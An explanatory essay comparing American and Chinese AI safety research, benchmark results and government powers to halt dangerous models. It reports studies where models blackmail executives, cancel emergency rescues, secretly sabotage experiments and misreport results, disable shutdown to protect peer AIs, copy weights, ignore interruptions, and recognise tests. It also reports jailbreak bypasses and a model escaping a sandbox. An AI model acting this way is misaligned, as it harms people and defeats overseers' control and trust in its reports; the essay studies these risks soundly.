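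Chinese teams have studied much the same safety questions as Western ones, including whether models can copy themselves, whether they deceive people, and whether they behave differently when they notice a test. At an event in Shanghai in July 2026, researchers presented a way to confine hazardous knowledge to particular parts of a model, so that a developer could switch those parts off or remove them. Anthropic had worked on a similar method with the company AE Studio. If the method proves reliable, it could be especially useful in China, where companies often publish their models' weights.

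Chinese researchers also follow Western work closely. When Tsinghua University opened an AI safety centre in Beijing that July, speakers cited Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and the British government's institute. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reports daily on American discussions of AI safety. Most safety knowledge is public, so a Chinese company that wanted to be careful could draw on research from both countries.

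In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do a good deal of safety research themselves, alongside the people who train the models, and independent nonprofits do additional research. China has hardly any such nonprofits, and most of its safety researchers work in universities, where even excellent research may not change how developers train their models.

Some Chinese companies seem to be doing more about safety. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's efforts to limit the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's attempts to stop its AI agents from cheating to earn rewards in training. DeepSeek's work addresses a fault that could contribute to an AI takeover, whereas Moonshot's is aimed at misuse.

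## How American and Chinese models behave in safety tests

If some companies take more care than others, the difference should show in how their models behave, whatever the companies publish about themselves.

Some tests measure resistance to misuse, or whether a model refuses to help a user who wants to cause harm. Propensity tests are more relevant to a misaligned takeover because they measure what a model tends to do on its own initiative when it has a chance to do harm.

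### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used a common jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

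Those figures describe one company's old models, and the results from 2026 are more mixed. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tested 18 models with five kinds of jailbreak. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave harmful answers to 0.7% of requests, close to the 0.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and far below the 18% for an earlier Kimi model.

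The other models varied widely in both countries. DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests, but a version that DeepSeek had specialised for long reasoning did so for 45%. Among American models, the rate ranged from under 0.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The American models averaged 9% and the Chinese ones 11%, although this part of the benchmark included no models from OpenAI or xAI.

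Kimi K2.5 did much worse on the most dangerous subjects, giving unsafe answers to 55% of Tong and colleagues' questions about weapons and other mass harm. The rate was 47% for GPT-5.2, 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the lowest rate of all 22 models, at 6%. These results seem to conflict with the independent assessment that Anthropic cites, in which Kimi K2.5 refused weapons requests far less often than leading American models. The two teams probably asked different questions, and a model's refusals can depend heavily on the wording.

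Z.ai's GLM-5.2 responded very differently to hacking requests depending on how they were worded. In July 2026 CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even though CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building working attacks on software and didn't state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

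The same month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. The two institutes had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full ability, so their test does not show whether those models would have refused.

CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2 has the opposite problem, because it tested the American models' refusals with the companies' filters on but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers may use. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 in August 2026, also warns that some refusal figures measure the provider's filter as well as the model. Testing an open-weight model without a filter is a fair way to assess misuse, because criminals can run it that way. But part of the gap in refusals comes from the filters, and that part is weak evidence of how well each company has aligned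 its model.

DeepSeek still seems to lag behind other Chinese companies on safety. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes tests by Neo Research, an AI safety laboratory in Singapore. A three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max.

### What models do on their own initiative

An independent study from May 2026 tested 22 models from nine developers, using fictional scenarios that Anthropic had designed the year before. Each model worked as an agent for a company. In one scenario it could blackmail an executive, and in another it could leak confidential documents. In the third, an executive who had ordered the model's shutdown was trapped in an overheating server room, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services.

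The researchers ran each model 100 times under each set of instructions and used GPT-4o to classify the results. They tested all 22 models on the blackmail scenario and ten on the other two. The table shows the rates for some of the newer models when the instructions included nothing special about safety.

| Model | Country | Blackmailed the executive | Left the executive to die |
|---|---|---|---|
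| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 95% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 99% | 91% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did harm in at most 1% of runs in all three scenarios, even when they were told that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also American but behaved much more like DeepSeek's models than like these three. Kimi K2.6 almost always let the rescuers come in one scenario but usually resorted to blackmail in another, so good behaviour in one scenario did not reliably predict good behaviour in the others.

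Simple instructions greatly reduced harmful behavior in some models. When the researchers told DeepSeek V4 Pro not to endanger people, it left the executive to die in about 10% to 13% of runs instead of 91%. Its blackmail rate fell less, from 99% to 64%. A careful business could therefore make V4 Pro much safer, but it would have to anticipate the danger.

The good American results are also recent. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 91% of runs, and Anthropic had reported 96% for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Both companies brought the rate down to almost zero in later models, while DeepSeek's rose from 72% to 99% over four models. Anthropic and OpenAI may have made their models better behaved in general, or they may have trained them on situations like these, since the scenarios were public.

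New scenarios help to distinguish these explanations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, made each model the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project was about to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent had already objected, but its managers had overruled it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it swapped the planned change for one that did nothing, then reported that the work had gone normally. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one run, when it made an unauthorised backup, and the other ten models never acted secretly. Most models sometimes interfered without permission and told the team about it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 10, DeepSeek V4 in eight, GPT-5.5 in seven and xAI's Grok 4.3 in three.

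Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are "not enough to rank models by rate". By their method of calculating uncertainty, a model that never sabotaged the work in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to 16%. They also refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scenario refined on DeepSeek V4 might have exposed more faults in that model.

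Still, models that do well in the old scenarios can fail in new ones. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000, and deleted the record of the payment. In a different run, it recognised the fraud, leaked the details to a lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A developer who trained hard against the excessive obedience in the first run could worsen the disobedience in the second, and vice versa.

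Some faults appear in every model that researchers have checked for them. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. They told the models about another AI they had worked with, which was now facing shutdown. All eight models took steps to protect it, although nobody had asked them to. The models made deliberate errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, and tried to copy the other AI's weights to another server. The rate of such behaviour reached 99% in some set-ups.

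Models that protect each other could make AI harder to control, because companies increasingly use one model to supervise another. A supervising model might give a false report if an accurate one would get the other model shut down, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). But when *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment, models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown, so the behaviour may not be loyalty among AIs.

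Models from different companies also behave differently when they supervise other AIs. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) put models in charge of a subordinate AI that refused to do a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor lied about the result. Models from every other company tested made threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely claimed that the task had been done.

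### Results from Chinese testers

Most of these tests come from Western researchers, who might have unintentionally designed them around the faults that Western companies already work on. Two large benchmarks from China provide a check on this possible bias.

Tong and colleagues' benchmark includes written questions about catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would gather power, resist shutdown or copy itself without permission. A separate part tests whether a model stops when a human interrupts a long task. The table shows how often each company's newest large model in the benchmark responded unsafely.

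| Model | Country | Catastrophic risks, average | Seeking power or escaping control | Ignoring an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 29% | 10% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | United States | 30% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 43% | 53% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 27% | 0% | 9% or less |
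| Qwen3-Max | China | 43% | 48% | 11% or less |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 50% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 56% | 50% | 33% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | China | 68% | 93% | 17% |

The two entries marked "or less" are uncertain because the published figures, 0.09 and 0.11, may be fractions instead of percentages.

The American models do better on catastrophic risks, averaging 27% against 49% for the Chinese models (lower is better). They do worse at stopping when interrupted, averaging 51% against 15% or less. Both matter for keeping control of an AI, so neither country's models do clearly better on the benchmark overall.

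GPT-5.2 never chose to seek power in the written questions, yet it ignored every interruption. Tong and colleagues interpret this as "goal fixation", meaning that the model puts finishing its task ahead of what people tell it. That would be a serious fault, but a rate of exactly 100% might also come from a quirk of the test. The written questions are limited too, because they measure what a model says it would do, which may differ from what it does with real tools.

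*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026), a project of Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 14 models on nine kinds of risk, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking came first with 74.9%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The American models averaged 71% and the Chinese ones 67%. Despite its overall lead, Kimi K2 Thinking tied for the lowest score on avoiding manipulation, at 1.1%.

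In both benchmarks, Moonshot's best models are the safest of the Chinese ones, GPT-5.2 does fairly well, and American models have a modest lead on average. Results for particular models differ, however. GPT-4o came second in DeepSight but gave unsafe answers to 61% of Tong and colleagues' questions about catastrophic risks, one of the higher rates. The average American lead is more believable because Chinese institutions found it, and any national bias would probably have favored Chinese models.

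### Do models behave well because they recognise the test?

Low rates of harm may partly reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Neo Research measured it with a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, which places a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation. The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness, Kimi K2.6 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%.

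On these figures, the developer that appears safest also has the model that is best at detecting tests. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not greater honesty. V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that the model could recognise the scenario as fictional, but it did not consistently act on this.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models, two from China's Alibaba and four from American developers. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would identify the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models from both countries, including fairly small ones, therefore have this ability.

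A little arithmetic shows how much recognition could be hiding. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well in those. If it does harm in a share *h* of all runs, its rate of harm in the runs where it does not recognise the test is:

harm when unaware = h / (1 − a)

If a model recognised 80% of tests, did no harm in those, and did harm in 1% of all runs, it would do harm in 5% of the runs where it was unaware. That is still far below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 91%. If Neo Research's figure for Kimi K2.6 applied to the server-room scenario, the same adjustment would raise Kimi's rate from 4% to 10%.

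The formula also shows that recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour. If Kimi K2.6 recognised 60% of tests and behaved well in all of them, it could blackmail the executive in at most 40% of runs, but it did so in 71%. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model and behaved by far the worst. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in four of the eight where it did not.

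*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a similar finding by Knecht and colleagues that a model's openly stated suspicion of being tested has only a limited effect on its behaviour.

The difficulty is greatest for the model with the best results. In the May 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs, whatever its instructions. This makes *a* 100% in the formula, and the answer is undefined because there are no other runs to examine. Claude also explained why protecting itself would not justify harming anyone, so it may well have refused in a real emergency too, but we cannot tell from this experiment. OpenAI does not show GPT-5.5's full reasoning to outside testers, so they cannot say how often it recognised the test.

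Recognising tests therefore probably makes the safest models look somewhat safer than they are. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them and DeepSeek's models, because other models that often recognise tests still behave badly.

Models may also behave better when they think someone is watching. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked documents in 65% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and in 87% when told that nobody would. The older GPT-4.1 showed a similar difference in how often it blackmailed someone. The models may have been avoiding detection or taken the mention of a compliance team as a hint to follow the rules.

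### Does censorship teach models to deceive?

Chinese developers train their models to follow the government's line on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. One hypothesis is that learning to hide facts about history teaches a model to deceive people more generally, which might include hiding its goals.

Training a model on political falsehoods might make it more dishonest about other subjects, since training on incorrect medical advice has had that effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, trained four open-weight models on ordinary examples mixed with some incorrect medical advice, and the models became more dishonest on unrelated subjects. Even when bad advice made up 1% of the examples, the dishonesty rate of one of Alibaba's models rose by about 30 percentage points.

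If the hypothesis is right, Chinese models should be less honest than American ones, and the most heavily censored models should be the least honest. To measure honesty with the MASK benchmark, testers ask a model a factual question in a neutral setting, then pressure it to say something else, and count how often it contradicts its first answer. In DeepSight, Zhang and colleagues used MASK and found that the American models gave honest answers 49% of the time on average and the Chinese models 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 75%, accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the American average drops to just under 44%.

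Tong and colleagues found a larger gap on their own deception test, which also partly uses MASK. The Chinese models deceived 49% of the time and the American ones 36%. Removing the three Claude models raises the American figure to 43%, so Claude accounts for about half of the gap.

The second prediction fits the evidence less well. In late 2025 CAISI measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. When questioned in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 64% for honesty on MASK, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 among 14 models, while DeepSeek R1 scored 41%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 36%.

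This counts against a strong effect of censorship on honesty. However, MASK is in English, and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with only 7% of the talking points when questioned in English. It might be less honest in Chinese. Agreeing with a talking point is also not always deception, because a model trained on a lot of official Chinese text may have learned the official version as fact.

A better experiment would take two copies of one model, train only one to censor, and compare their honesty in both languages on nonpolitical subjects. Until someone does this, censorship gives little reason to expect Chinese AI to be more deceptive about its own goals. How a company trains its models to be honest seems to matter more. Liu and colleagues report large differences in honesty between model families, even among models of similar size and accuracy, and suggest that training data and alignment methods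 help explain them.

### Is the company or the country a better guide?

Among the newest models, rates in the server-room scenario vary widely within each country, from 0% to 86% for American models and from 4% to 91% for Chinese ones. Claude and Gemini behave very differently even though both are American, so knowing only that a model is American is not enough to predict its behaviour.

However, a model's company is not clearly a better guide than its country to how it scores on Tong and colleagues' questions about catastrophic risks. Across all 22 models, company accounts for about 47% of the variation in scores and country for about 16%. But sorting the models at random into ten companies would account for about 43% by chance, because the groups are so small, while sorting them at random into two countries would account for only about 5%.

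A company's safety results can change quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI's rate of unsafe answers on these questions fell from 61% with GPT-4o to 15% with GPT-5.2, and Moonshot's fell from 52% to 27% between two versions of Kimi K2. ByteDance's rose slightly, from 65% to 68%. The best guide to a model's behaviour is therefore a test of that model. Without one, the company's latest models are a better guide than its older ones. If only the country is known, there is reason to expect slightly better behaviour from an American model.

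Much of that American advantage comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The propensity tests give little reason to prefer that Google, rather than Moonshot, build the first superintelligence.

All these results are weak evidence about superintelligence. DeepSeek V4 Pro's behavior in the server-room scenario is a bad sign, but OpenAI had a model with a 91% blackmail rate and fixed the problem within a few versions. DeepSeek might do the same before anyone builds something far more powerful.

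The good results are harder to extend to a superintelligence, because it might recognise every test. Like Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the blackmail scenario, it would then have a perfect record but no runs showing how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Its developers would need some way to examine its goals through its internal workings before giving it enough power to do harm.

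## What governments require and whether they would stop a dangerous system

If a company missed the danger in its own model, or saw it and carried on, its government might be the only institution able to stop the project. The government would have to find out in time, want to stop the work, and have the means to do so. Its chance of success is therefore a product:

P(stops it) = P(finds out in time) × P(wants to stop it) × P(can stop it)

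Each term applies only if the earlier conditions hold. Because the terms are multiplied together, a powerful and determined government can still fail if it learns of the danger too late.

### What China's rules cover

Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years. He thinks the regulations did not dramatically slow innovation.

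A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Developers of large foundation models also need a security assessment. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a study of who controls AI policy in each country, describes this registration system as the main way generative AI gets official clearance.

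China's AI rules began as a way to control information. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and the first risk listed in the standard for testing chatbots is content that violates "core socialist values". Regulators have since used the same tools for other purposes. Companies must label AI-generated content, companion chatbots face strict rules, and safeguards for AI agents are starting to appear. Network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and the national emergency plan lists AI among the risks officials should prepare for.

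Little of this deals with losing control of an AI. The main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, applies only to services offered to the public, so a company can train a model and use it for its own research without registering it. A misaligned system could do great damage at that stage.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025, is the closest thing the country has to an official list of extreme risks. It covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by severity. But it is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

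China could add tests for dangerous abilities to its existing licensing system more easily than a country without such a system could create one. Chinese officials already know which companies offer large models, and those companies are used to submitting test results. But regulators would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

The Chinese government would also need someone able to judge test results. The Asia Society found no Chinese agency that specialises in frontier model risks and has authority over all the ministries involved. The technical institutes that can test models cannot order a company to stop, while the security services and economic planners have power but little testing expertise. A warning from the Cyberspace Administration of China would probably reach the top quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that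 oversees it.

The Chinese Communist Party can halt a company without an AI law. In November 2020 regulators blocked the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 the government banned most for-profit school tutoring. The party could shut down a training run at DeepSeek or Alibaba in much the same way, but it could not recall a model whose weights a company had already published.

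### Would the party see AI as a rival?

The argument that China would use this power draws on Victor Shih's interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The party does not tolerate organisations that might compete with it for control of the country. An AI that nobody could correct would be a far more capable competitor than a church or a billionaire. The party would therefore want to know early if a system was slipping out of control, and it could place officials in companies and government agencies to watch for this. Protecting its own rule would be reason enough to act, even if it did not care about humanity.

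Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has a 30% chance of finding out about a dangerous system in time, an 80% chance of then wanting to stop it and a 90% chance of being able to. Its overall chance of stopping the system is about 22%. If the American figures were 50%, 40% and 70%, the overall chance would be 14%, so China would be more likely to stop the system even though it was less likely to find out about it in time.

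The argument is mainly about the second number, but the most common objection is about the first, the chance of finding out in time. Local officials in China have often hidden bad news from their superiors. An engineer who discovered a problem would have to report it privately to the right official, because the state has punished people who spoke publicly about real dangers. If these obstacles halved China's chance of finding out in time, its overall chance of stopping a dangerous system would fall to about 11%, below the American one.

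Another objection is that Beijing wants to catch up. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster in critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Zhou Li's essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) expresses the same ambition, describing Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having broken through together and the gap with the United States as still narrowing. A government that has waited years to catch up may be reluctant to stop just as it does. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) found that Beijing was giving safety a higher priority without separating it from competition and technological progress.

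The party might also fail to recognise a misaligned AI as a rival. It has long experience of human opponents, who usually need followers and money. A misaligned AI could appear perfectly loyal because its training rewarded it for giving the approved answer to every political question. The CAC's tests would not expose it, since they mostly check a model's answers. The AI might be helping the party monitor its own members, and the more officials relied on it for that, the less they would want to switch it off.

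American leaders don't want an AI to overthrow them either, so Shih's argument favours China only if the party is more alert to the threat or quicker to act on it. The party's record with private companies makes it plausible that it would act quickly once the danger was obvious. That record is much weaker evidence that it would act in time against a system that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped.

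### What *Qiushi* says about survival

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's leading theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, AI might develop unexpected goals, which could threaten human survival.

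The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Much of the rest is about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, poor countries' lack of computing power, and unnamed countries that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. But the sentence appeared again on the journal's website on 27 November, in a shorter article called *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so its inclusion was probably deliberate.

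A companion piece, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It proposes that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these matters would not help much with a misaligned superintelligence, though the journal argues that small successes would build trust.

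*Qiushi* had discussed a real loss of control in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a hacking test. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they broke through the barrier, worked out that the AI-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), Zhong Yan wrote that a growing number of people considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for putting too little emphasis on safety.

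That explanation suits Beijing, and a Chinese company might have made the same mistake. Still, the party is now telling its officials that AI could escape human control, which makes it harder for them to dismiss a warning as science fiction. An article in *Qiushi* does not bind any company, and Zhong also insists that rejecting AI development is not the answer.

Other state media have raised the subject. Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* reprints a China Daily interview that includes the question of what would happen if a superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent". The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

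### American laws and bills

The US government has no general power to approve or stop a frontier model. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that only money and physical limits constrain the AI race, because Washington has resisted state initiatives and left regulation to Congress.

Some states have acted anyway. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send those summaries to the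 state.

SB 53 therefore deals with loss of control more directly than China's binding rules do. But its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. These laws make officials more likely to find out about a danger but do little to help them stop it.

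Three major federal proposals would go further, according to a December 2026 survey by the newsletter Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast models' abilities grow, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Congress has passed none of the three.

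President Trump's position has moved back and forth. In September 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Nobody could confidently predict from these statements what he would do if a company reported that it was losing control of a model.

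His administration has some of the expertise it would need. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for their ability to help spread nuclear weapons. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from five leading companies, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release. The Asia Society says the White House forced out a new head of CAISI in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic.

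An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Security agencies use a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary. It mostly addresses cyberattacks, so a model could be safe by its standards and still have dangerous goals.

### The order against Anthropic

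Ten days later the government showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Tech Policy Press reports that officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

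The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

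Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export the models. The US government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The order's legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

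The government changed course before the courts settled the matter. It let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions, which included looking for security risks, reporting malicious activity and working with the government on rules for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

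The government's stated worry was misuse. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the problem down, but other laboratories could check this claim. The company still trained a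 new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests.

There are signs that politics played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order, and the government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

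However, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners that same month at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. The most likely explanation is that they sincerely feared cyberattacks and that a bad relationship with Anthropic made them harsher. None of the reasons they gave concerned a model escaping its makers' control.

The order is therefore good evidence that the US government can act within days when it wants to, but much weaker evidence that it could stop an AI takeover, because Anthropic's American staff could still run, study and train both models. If Fable had been misaligned, the order would have left it running inside the company while shutting out some of the researchers best able to find the fault. An order meant to prevent a takeover would have to cover training and internal use.

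| Stage | What China can do | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No specific approval needed, but the party can order a company to stop | No approval needed, and no law written for stopping a training run |
| Internal use | Public registration rules do not apply | California receives summaries of catastrophic risks |
| Release | Requires registration and a security assessment for public services | Can ask for up to 30 days of voluntary review |
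| After release | Can shut down a service, but cannot recall published weights | Has used export controls to restrict access, on doubtful legal grounds |

### Money and lobbying

A government is less likely to stop a project when powerful people would lose money. Private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, compared with $12 billion in China. Adding the highest estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion, brings the Chinese total to about $68 billion, less than a quarter of American private investment.

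A company that needs investors' confidence has a reason to resist a halt, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who could order one. Anthropic is an example. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when the export order arrived. It had reportedly refused the administration's earlier request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility with the government could have endangered the share sale.

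The government may acquire a financial interest in AI companies. Zhou writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been encouraging the leading ones to discuss transferring about 5% of their shares to a vehicle the government chooses. If the shares were transferred, officials who halted a company would also reduce the value of a public asset.

American companies have often used competition with China to argue against restrictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells technology to the government, soon helped sponsor an article comparing the competition to the space race. Transformer argues that the idea of a race has crowded out useful policy in both countries and made cooperation harder.

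The story would be a better argument against regulation if safety rules were expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would hurt or help the United States. That is plausible for rules about testing and reporting, but it would not be true of an order to stop training for a year, which a government might need to issue if it found a dangerous system.

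### When China has put other goals first

China's government sometimes accepts slower progress in AI to get something else it wants. In December 2025, Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" because he thought it gave away an American advantage. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips because it wanted them to support domestic manufacturers.

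This shows patience, but not caution about AI. Beijing gave up some computing power so that it would depend less on the United States later, and a secure supply of domestic chips could help it build more powerful AI. Trump's decision to let an American company sell to the country's main rival also shows that Washington does not always put winning the race first.

Chinese authorities have also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI. If companies cannot dismiss people after automating their jobs, AI saves them less money, so they have less reason to buy it. These rulings could slow AI companies' growth and, unlike the chip policy, do not obviously help China's AI industry in the long run.

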